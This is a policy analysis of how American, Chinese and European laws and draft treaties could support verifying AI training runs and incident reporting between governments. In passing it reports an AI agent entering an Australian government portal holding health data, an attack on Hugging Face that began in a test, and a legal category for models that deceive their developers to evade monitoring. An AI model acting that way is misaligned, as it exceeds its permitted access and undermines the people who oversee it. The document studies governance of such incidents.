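From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires this. The Illinois law sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor with access to internal records might notice that a company had understated its computing power. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as Volkswagen did with the services that tested its cars, and the audit covers compliance with the Illinois law, not the size of training runs.

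### California's training-data law

American law comes closer to requiring the sources of data than either of the invented treaty's other two facts. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013, another Californian law, has required developers who make generative AI available to the public in the state to post documentation on their websites about the data they used for training. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises the duty, which covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one.

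The documentation must give a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The developer may give the number of data points as a general range. As with the EU's summary, an outsider could not estimate the computing power from such a range.

AB 2013 has no minimum size, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not. But it does not apply to a system that a developer builds for national security and offers only to a federal body. It also has no penalty clause, so a case over a false summary would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

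### What the federal government can ask

These state laws cannot supply the declarations for a treaty. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and the federal government represents the country abroad, so an American National Authority would have to be federal.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came much closer to what such an authority would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American companies' chemical declarations, would have run the system. Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau whether it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. It would then have answered questions about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests.

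The rule also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster in the example sustains 2 × 10¹⁹, so its owner would have had to report it only if its theoretical maximum was more than five times that. The company would have had to report its run either way. The rule required reports of plans as well as activity, so the bureau could have learned of the 100-day run before it began, which verification would need.

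The department proposed the rule to carry out an executive order of President Joe Biden's. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. This also removed the prospect of a serious punishment for lying. A person who knowingly gives false information to the federal government risks five years in prison under the general law that also covers chemical reports, but that law does not normally cover statements to a state office.

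Since then, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises and older powers. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives officials no power to demand anything. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has an open inquiry into AI companies. It can order a company to answer questions in writing, and a wilfully false answer is a crime. But the commission looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, and would have little reason to ask where a company trained a model or how many chips it used.

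Two bills in Congress would create federal duties for AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would let the department order them to slow or shut down a system. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

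The Kill Switch bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The run in the example would meet the cost threshold if a chip-hour cost more than about 83 cents. It would not meet the revenue threshold, because a model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill would not apply until the year after the model earned at least $500 million.

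The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline in November that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

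Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, and many of them want stricter AI laws. But Trump remains president, and for that reason Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December.

Whether federal law replaces state law also affects how honest the system would be. A president who wanted to protect a leading AI company could tell federal officials not to ask about it, but the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, whom he does not control, could still sue the company if it lied to the public about its risks. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal law that replaced them would remove these independent enforcers.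 That loss could be worth accepting for a good federal reporting law, but probably not for a weak one.

### China's filing rules

In China, a company's duties depend on whether it offers a service to the public, not on the size of its training run. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company must file details of a recommendation algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, it must report the algorithm's type and field of use and submit a self-assessment.

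The CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply the filing duty to chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public that could influence opinion, and add a security assessment. In practice, companies seek the regulator's clearance before they launch, so the process is closer to Britain's licensing of the most dangerous chemicals than to its annual reporting.

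The Measures also require developers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical standards for some of these requirements. A company should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Much of the checking concerns political and other prohibited content, which is unrelated to how powerful a model is.

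Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, officials can inspect a provider. The provider must cooperate and explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. No American state law gives officials such a direct right to question a developer about its data. The Measures do not require providers to report the computing power used in training, but the scale of the data would help an expert estimate it.

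The specific penalty for lying in an algorithm filing is low. The authorities can cancel a filing obtained with false material and issue a warning. In serious cases they can also suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). As in the EU, the threat of losing the service must worry a company far more than the fine. Other laws on data and cybersecurity carry heavier penalties.

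The Measures do not apply to a company or research institute that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could complete a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own use, for foreign customers or for the military without filing anything under them. They also do not require developers to report where a run took place. This matters because Chinese developers have been able to rent restricted American chips through data centres in other countries, a practice that a US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 is meant to curb, according to Lau and colleagues. The data centre's records of such a run would also be in that country.

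Beijing could still find out about an unreleased model. China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and few large companies would refuse. The lack of a routine duty to declare large training runs matters more to other governments. If Chinese law required a declaration for every large run, foreign officials could ask to see it, and a missing declaration would be suspicious. Without that requirement, a Chinese official who says he has no record of a run may be telling the truth.

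### How the laws score

The table scores each law on the five parts of a working implementing law.

| Law | Who reports | What and when | Access for inspectors | Penalty for lying | Passing reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Partly: risks and incidents | No | Partly: up to $1 million, large developers only | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Partly: risks, incidents and a company disclosure | No | Partly: up to $3 million | No |
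| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Partly: risks and incidents | Partly: private auditors from 2028 | Partly: up to $3 million | No |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Partly: an outline of training data | No | No penalty of its own | No |
| China's filing and generative AI rules | Partly: public services only | Partly: algorithms and data | Yes | Partly: small fines, or loss of the service | No |

Even China's law, which scores best on access, gives it only to Chinese officials. The abandoned American rule of 2024 would have scored higher than any of the state laws on company reporting and penalties, but it had no provision for foreign inspectors either.

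California's officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The provision does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients, and it does not mention the quarterly summaries on internal use. There is no sign that New York or Illinois goes further. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. That ban might not cover treaty inspectors, but a Chinese implementing law would need to make that explicit.

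### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to send each other one kind of information, about AI incidents. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account but called the technology AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

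Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term included a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

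Suppose an AI agent built by a Californian company breaks into a hospital's network in Shanghai, and the company notices the next day. If the break-in meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The office may then inform the federal government, but doesn't have to. Federal officials would decide whether to use the channel to Beijing. The hospital might spend weeks investigating a suspected American attack before anyone in Beijing heard that it was an accident.

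Chinese law has similar gaps. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. That helps Beijing learn about damage to a network in China, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had entered a network in Ohio. Either government could therefore fail to report an incident through the channel without lying, because the information never reached it.

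The two governments could depart from Triolo's order of steps and start by exchanging whatever they already know. Several experts whom VOA interviewed would count an initial conversation about risks as a success. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed some incidents voluntarily, but companies have the most reason to withhold incidents that would embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Triolo is probably right that the two governments can rely on a reporting channel only if the law requires companies to report incidents. Both countries would need such a law, or one government would send reports and receive none.

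The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

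In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

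Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An unwritten understanding may still influence the leaders' actions, but without a text, legislatures have nothing to turn into duties for companies and other governments cannot hold either country to specific terms.

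Politics in Washington will probably keep the arrangement modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, supports the dialogue but says it cannot be allowed "to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. But a reporting duty for companies would not require much trust between the two governments. Each could impose one for its own purposes, since it would want to know about such incidents even if it never told the other.

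### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that held health data. The government learned of it only months later. Australia is an ally of the United States, and neither government had an obvious reason to hide the incident from the other, so the delay is a useful test of what American law would have required.

SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

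- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

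If an agent broke into a portal and read data without hurting anyone, the incident would not fit the first three categories. It would fit the fourth only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI and the deception had made a catastrophe more likely. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The narrower wording means companies need not report every malfunction, but it also leaves out the type of intrusion that Triolo expects a channel between governments to handle.

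The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. Both require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but they follow California's template, so they may well leave out the same incidents. New York's original 2025 Act had a broader list, including a critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a model, so it might have covered the portal.

The federal Kill Switch bill would leave a different gap because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered it. A developer might be able to exempt almost any early incident from such a law by calling the work a test.

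Even with a broader definition, the law would have required OpenAI to report only to an office in California. That office could have told Washington, and Washington could have told Australia, but the law would not have required either to do so. An implementing law could close this gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign network within a fixed time, whether or not it happened during a test, and requiring the federal government to pass the report to the affected country. The portal's owner could then check the company's account against its own logs.

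## What draft AI agreements say about national law

Neither the American nor the Chinese laws on AI implement a treaty. Diplomats and researchers have drafted international agreements on AI, and these drafts rely on national law to very different degrees. Much of the difference depends on whether the drafters expect the company or its government to cheat.

### A treaty that lets each party choose

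The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training runs.

Article 3 sets stricter rules for governments than for companies. Public authorities, and companies working for them, must follow the Convention's principles. A party must also address the risks of all other companies' AI in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can apply the Convention's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend its declaration at any time.

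According to the Dutch Treaty Database, only the EU, Ukraine and Norway have made such a declaration. Norway will apply the Convention's obligations to companies. The EU's promise to use its AI Act covers only companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and Ukraine has not named its measures. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration.

The company in the example would probably have no duties under this treaty during its 100-day run, whichever option its home state chose. The Convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

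The Convention's follow-up mechanism relies on reports. Within two years of joining, each party must tell a Conference of the Parties what it has done about public authorities and companies, and it must report periodically after that. A government could truthfully report that it had only asked its companies to act responsibly. Each party must also have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. The Conference can discuss the treaty's application and make recommendations, but the Convention does not provide for country visits like those of the OECD's working group on bribery.

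The first reports are some way off because the treaty needs four more ratifications. At least three must come from Council of Europe members, since the EU is not a member. BABL AI explains that the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four states ratified in January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May 2027, and their first reports would be due by May 2029. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but it seems unlikely to ratify while the White House opposes global governance of AI. China has not signed.

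The loose clause lets a country with no AI law join now and tighten its declaration later. But for verification, the Convention adds almost nothing to a party's existing law.

### Certifying a country's law

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put international standards into its statutes and show that it could reliably enforce them.

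Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. Other countries then act on the standards. The United States, for instance, can ban airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also grades countries on whether their systems achieve 11 practical outcomes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks audits of this kind as more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than inspections of data centres.

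Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The company in the example would have to describe its training run, data and hardware to its own regulator before starting the run. The data centre would separately have to account for the chips it had bought and report that a customer was training a frontier model. If the company reported a false figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator could compare it with the data centre's information. The AI laws of California and the EU put no comparable duty on the data centre.

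Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two versions. In the basic version, each country decides whether to impose these restrictions. In the strong version, a country must write them into its own law before it can earn a certificate, so a government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Harack says neither version needs a treaty. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version could collapse quickly, because the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

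The import ban would be hard to apply. Suppose a carmaker used a model from an uncertified country to design a braking system. A customs officer could not tell this from the car and would have to rely on yet another company declaration, made under another national law.

The aviation precedent is most encouraging for countries that lack expertise. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Many of the governments that have not passed a full chemical weapons law could probably use similar help.

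The precedent is less convincing for the United States and China. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with the leading developers, because international staff who saw enough to judge a model's safety would probably learn secrets that could then spread. International auditors would therefore know least about the most important companies. The proposal quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company and said that a sign from the building's owner might be less credible. Trager and colleagues use the remark to support an optional service in which the new organisation would monitor companies for any state that asked. The remark is just as good an argument against letting the most advanced states inspect their own companies.

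The threat of losing trade is also weaker against a large economy. Few governments would want to ban every product made with American AI, so they would have a strong reason to overlook American failings.

The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, on the grounds that companies lead the field and arms control is slow. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. Starting with companies may be sensible, but a government could take its most sensitive training run out of the system by running the project itself.

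### Duties on every chip owner

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The example company's run is 170 times the largest permitted size.

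The draft would need far-reaching national laws. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, like the chips in the example, reaching the 10²⁴ limit would take them

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. One such group of chips is therefore not much of a threat, but several hundred working together would be. A limit this low would cover universities, hospitals and small firms, and foreign inspectors could not find all their chips alone. Scher and colleagues expect domestic police to help, using mandatory reports, supply-chain records and electricity consumption, alongside intelligence agencies. Chip owners would have little reason to report truthfully unless their own state punished those who did not.

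The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need only

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

in four years, close to the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. Power meters cannot detect a new idea, so this part of the agreement depends on national laws that forbid people to do certain work. The draft looks to past restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The US chemical weapons act would be an awkward model, though, since it lets the president refuse inspections.

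International monitoring would supplement these laws. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and would check that permitted runs used only approved methods. They could also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so each would keep its own means of checking.

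Critics could fairly object that these laws would give governments new powers to track scientists and control computing. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow, transparent and under multilateral control. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but this will mainly persuade people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. They acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist.

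### Monitoring designed for governments that lie

Three technical reports from 2024 and 2025 focus on what a government might hide. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat, and Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to conceal violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that has to show its compliance the "Prover" and the state that checks it the "Verifier". They also assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to check small sites too.

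The tools are mostly devices that both sides have examined and trust. One kind would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner declared. Another would measure electricity use to check whether the declared work accounted for it. Harack and colleagues also want a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run checks without exposing either side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart would use a mutually trusted site to rerun part of a declared job.

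Some of the same people worked on these reports and the other proposals. Trager and Harack wrote both the certification proposal and the Oxford report on technical verification, and Scher worked on the MIRI draft and two of the technical reports. The proposals differ partly because they address different problems. Certification is meant to bring many countries' rules for companies up to a minimum standard, whereas the technical reports examine how one rival country could check another.

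| Proposal | What national law must do | Who would learn the run's true size | What could expose a lying government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Whatever each party chooses for companies | Probably nobody, as the run ends before release | Nothing in the treaty |
| Jurisdictional certification | License large runs, developers and data centres | The national regulator | An audit, if the auditors see the right files |
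| MIRI draft | Ban large runs and some research, and make chip owners report | Inspectors at monitored sites | Inspections, interviews and intelligence |
| Technical monitoring | Let devices and inspectors in | The other government, once the devices work | Readings from the devices |

Most of the verification devices do not work well enough yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

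### When the government hides the run

Suppose the home state knows that the run took 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP but declares 5 × 10²⁵. Its licensing law is thorough and its regulator has plenty of trained staff, so the International AI Organization would probably certify the state. Britain had capable investigators and strong legal powers when it ended the BAE inquiry, and an audit of its laws and staff would not have shown why ministers wanted the case dropped.

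The best argument for technical monitoring is that a power meter both sides trust gives the same reading whatever the home state's prosecutors want.

But the devices depend on national law too. A private company usually owns the data centre, and in the United States it could refuse entry until officials obtained a warrant. Some law has to make the owner accept the equipment, keep it running and leave its seals alone. A government that wanted to cheat could repeal that law or quietly stop enforcing it. Other governments would notice if the readings stopped, though, whereas a false declaration can look like a true one. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would not force a state to let inspectors back in, as Iran's case shows.

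A device also gives verifiers no information about a data centre they do not know exists, and a cheating state's police will not look for its secret site. Because only a few companies make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. Tracking also relies on law, but on the law of the countries where the chips are made, which the cheating government usually does not control. It would work less well against a state that makes its own chips.

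### When the company hides the run

National law is much more useful when a company is deceiving its own government, because the officials who enforce the law want the truth. Devices at a known site might also catch a false figure, but they would miss other things the parties want to know.

The invented treaty requires the company to declare where its data came from. A verifier might confirm that the company trained its model on the declared dataset, but only contracts, emails and staff could show whether a broker had obtained part of it illegally. A network tap would not reveal that engineers had found a dangerous capability and left it out of a report. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are also meant for thousands of chips running for months, so they would not cover an incident like the one at the Australian portal, which Australia needed the company to report.

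Earlier cases suggest that measurements work best when someone can also demand an explanation. Road tests raised suspicions about Volkswagen, but the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests only after regulators pressed it. Samples exposed South Korea's plutonium work, while the country disclosed its laser enrichment because it had a legal duty to declare research.

The technical reports rely on people as well as devices. Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and point to strong precedents, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

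The reliability of whistleblowers and interviews probably depends on whom the staff have reason to fear. An engineer who reports her employer to an honest government can expect some protection from its courts, but she may go to prison if she tells foreign inspectors that her government has lied. These sources are therefore likely to be least reliable when the state is cheating, which the technical reports treat as the most serious concern. A treaty could require each party to let employees speak to inspectors despite confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws. A government that planned to cheat would have good reason to resist such a rule, and it could still punish employees under another law.

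For the next few years, governments could not rely on the devices. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology, so an early agreement would depend on inspectors and on the national laws that let them in. That might be enough for an agreement on sharing incident reports, where neither side gains much by lying. It would be a weak basis for a strict US-China limit on training runs, because either government might think a secret run worth the risk. Waiting for better devices is also risky. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government data centres exist today, but warn that states may build them as they come to see what superintelligence could do for them.

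## How other governments could tell whether a state applies its law honestly

Until monitoring devices work better, governments would have to judge each other's honesty from other evidence. The table compares how eight cases were discovered in which a company or a state deceived others or failed in its duties.

| Case | Who deceived or failed | National law in place? | What exposed it | How long it took |
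|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, plutonium work in 1982 | Scientists at a state institute; the state sent the IAEA false reports | Yes, a national accounting system | IAEA samples | Almost 22 years |
| South Korea, laser enrichment in 2000 | Scientists at the same institute | Not until the Additional Protocol took effect in 2004 | The state's first declaration under the protocol | About four and a half years |
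| Iran, Kalaye Electric | The government | A safeguards agreement, but no Additional Protocol | IAEA samples | Eight months after the false statement, five years after the first tests |
| Syria, chemical stockpile | The government | None reported | Samples, documents and attacks, then the government's fall | Over 12 years for the hidden bombs |
| United States, chemical declarations | The government, by filing late | Not until October 1998 | The missed deadline | No time at all |
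| Britain, BAE's Saudi contracts | The government, by ending the inquiry and withholding information | Yes, though the bribery law was outdated | A lawsuit by two campaign groups | 14 months for the ministers' letters |
| BAE's statements to American agencies | The company | Yes, American law | American prosecutors | Eight to ten years |
| Volkswagen | The company; the German regulator did not notice | Yes, an EU ban | Road tests by researchers, then American regulators | 16 months from the tests to the admission, after years of sales |

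A relevant national law was in force throughout four of the eight cases, so having a law did not by itself make a country's reports reliable. In six cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the home government. South Korea's laser enrichment is the main exception, because a new legal duty prompted the disclosure. The other is the American delay, which every other member could see because the declarations had not arrived.

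The deceptions in the table usually took years to expose. Even Iran's statement about Kalaye Electric, which was exposed fastest, took eight months, more than twice as long as the example company's training run. The true record is probably worse, because the table cannot include deceptions that nobody has exposed. The table also leaves out governments that enforced their laws without incident, so it cannot show how common dishonesty is.

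### The text of the law and the enforcement record

A good sign of honesty is hard for a dishonest government to imitate. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of how states make their intentions believable, explains that a resolved party can set itself apart by doing something that an unresolved one is unlikely to do because it would have to give up too much.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists licensing and registration requirements for AI among the signals whose cost a government pays at the start. But a register costs about as much for a state that plans to exempt one favoured company as for an honest state. A signal can distinguish the two only if it costs the cheating state more.

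The text of a law is therefore the easiest signal to fake, because a government can pass a strict act and never use it. Outsiders can learn more from a law that openly limits verification. Published statutes gave the American president the power to refuse chemical inspections, for example, and suspended Iran's cooperation in 2025. The absence of such provisions is much weaker evidence that a state applies its law honestly, since a minister can still decline to send a company a notice.

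Some clauses are riskier for a government that plans to cheat, because they give power to people who could expose it. A law could allow prosecutors to charge a company over a false declaration without a minister's consent, or protect engineers who speak to foreign inspectors. These clauses are stronger evidence of honesty in a country with independent courts, because a government that controls its judges gives up little power by passing them.

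The enforcement record shows what officials do with their powers, but a record without violations is ambiguous. Suppose that ten companies in one country each file two declarations a year for three years, or sixty in all. If officials check honestly, each declaration has a 3% chance of revealing a violation. These inputs are invented. The chance that honest officials find nothing is

0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16,

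or 16%. A government that only pretends to check will always find nothing. A clean record is therefore about six times as likely under sham enforcement as under honest enforcement (1 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 6).

On that evidence, a foreign government that had put the chance of sham enforcement at 10% should raise it to about 40%, which would justify more questions but hardly an accusation.

The result also depends heavily on the 3% figure. At 1%, honest officials would have a clean record 55% of the time, and the ratio would fall below two to one. Nobody outside the country knows the right figure, and it should be lower where the law deters companies from lying. If each of Britain's 348 declarations of Schedule 2 activity had a 3% chance of leading to a prosecution, the chance of no prosecutions would be about 1 in 40,000. Yet nobody seems to have been prosecuted, and sham enforcement is not the most likely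 reason.

A cheating state can also appear to enforce its law by fining a small company for a late form. Other governments should therefore look at whom a state punishes, since a case against its leading developer would hurt the state more. Even then, the state could repay the developer's fine through government contracts.

### Reviews by other governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews whether its members have laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and whether those laws work. Officials from other member countries carry out the reviews (FATF 2013). According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country under review supplies information about its results, and the assessors visit it. The country can comment on their draft, but the assessors alone decide the text and ratings they propose to the full membership.

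FATF assessors give each country two sets of grades. One rates its laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. The other rates it on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate money laundering and punish the offenders. The methodology for the current round (FATF, 2022) puts the burden of proof on the country, and assessors who receive no evidence must conclude that its system is not effective. Under that rule, Britain's failure to answer questions in the OECD's review of the BAE case would have counted against it.

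The methodology also addresses some of the ways a state might mislead its reviewers. Assessors should compare a country's account of its own risks with other credible sources rather than accept it uncritically. They must not treat the assessment as a statistical exercise, because a high number of cases does not always mean the system is achieving its aims. They also look at how the steps of enforcement connect, since good investigators achieve little if prosecutors never bring the cases to court, which is roughly what happened to the BAE inquiry.

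The results suggest that outsiders learn little about enforcement from laws alone. In April 2022 FATF (2022) published a summary of its reviews of 120 countries and territories:

| Subject | Satisfactory laws | Effective in practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 recommendations | 76% | No single grade |
| Supervision of banks and other businesses | No figure in the summary | 10% |
| Finding out who really owns a company | 52% | 9% |

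At most about one in six countries with satisfactory laws on company ownership applied them effectively. FATF blames a "tick box" approach, in which governments adopt rules without focusing on results. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because FATF updated the grades for laws after follow-up reviews but took the grades for results from the original reports, and some countries may have become more effective since.

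FATF publishes both sets of grades, and its *Consolidated assessment ratings* includes the first results of the new round, from 2025 onwards. FATF's members adopted reviews of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Countries now also receive a list of the most important improvements to make, with deadlines. FATF puts countries with serious deficiencies on a public blacklist and calls on other countries to protect the financial system from them.

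Reviewers from other governments could grade a state on whether its officials detect understated training runs and whether they pursue the largest companies. The reviewers should choose which declarations to trace from the company's form to the data centre's records, because the state would offer its best files. To deceive them, a state would have to invent consistent records and rely on officials and company staff to repeat the same story in interviews. That is much harder than passing a law, but a state that had falsified only one declaration might go undetected if the reviewers picked others.

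Finding suitable reviewers would be harder than in finance. Dozens of countries have large banks and experienced bank supervisors, but the United States and China host most of the leading AI developers. Reviewers from other countries might lack the expertise, and the United States and China, as rivals, would be reluctant to show their companies' files to each other's reviewers.

### Matching the trade in chips

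Trade records can be harder to falsify because two governments keep them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling of American chips that China is not allowed to buy.

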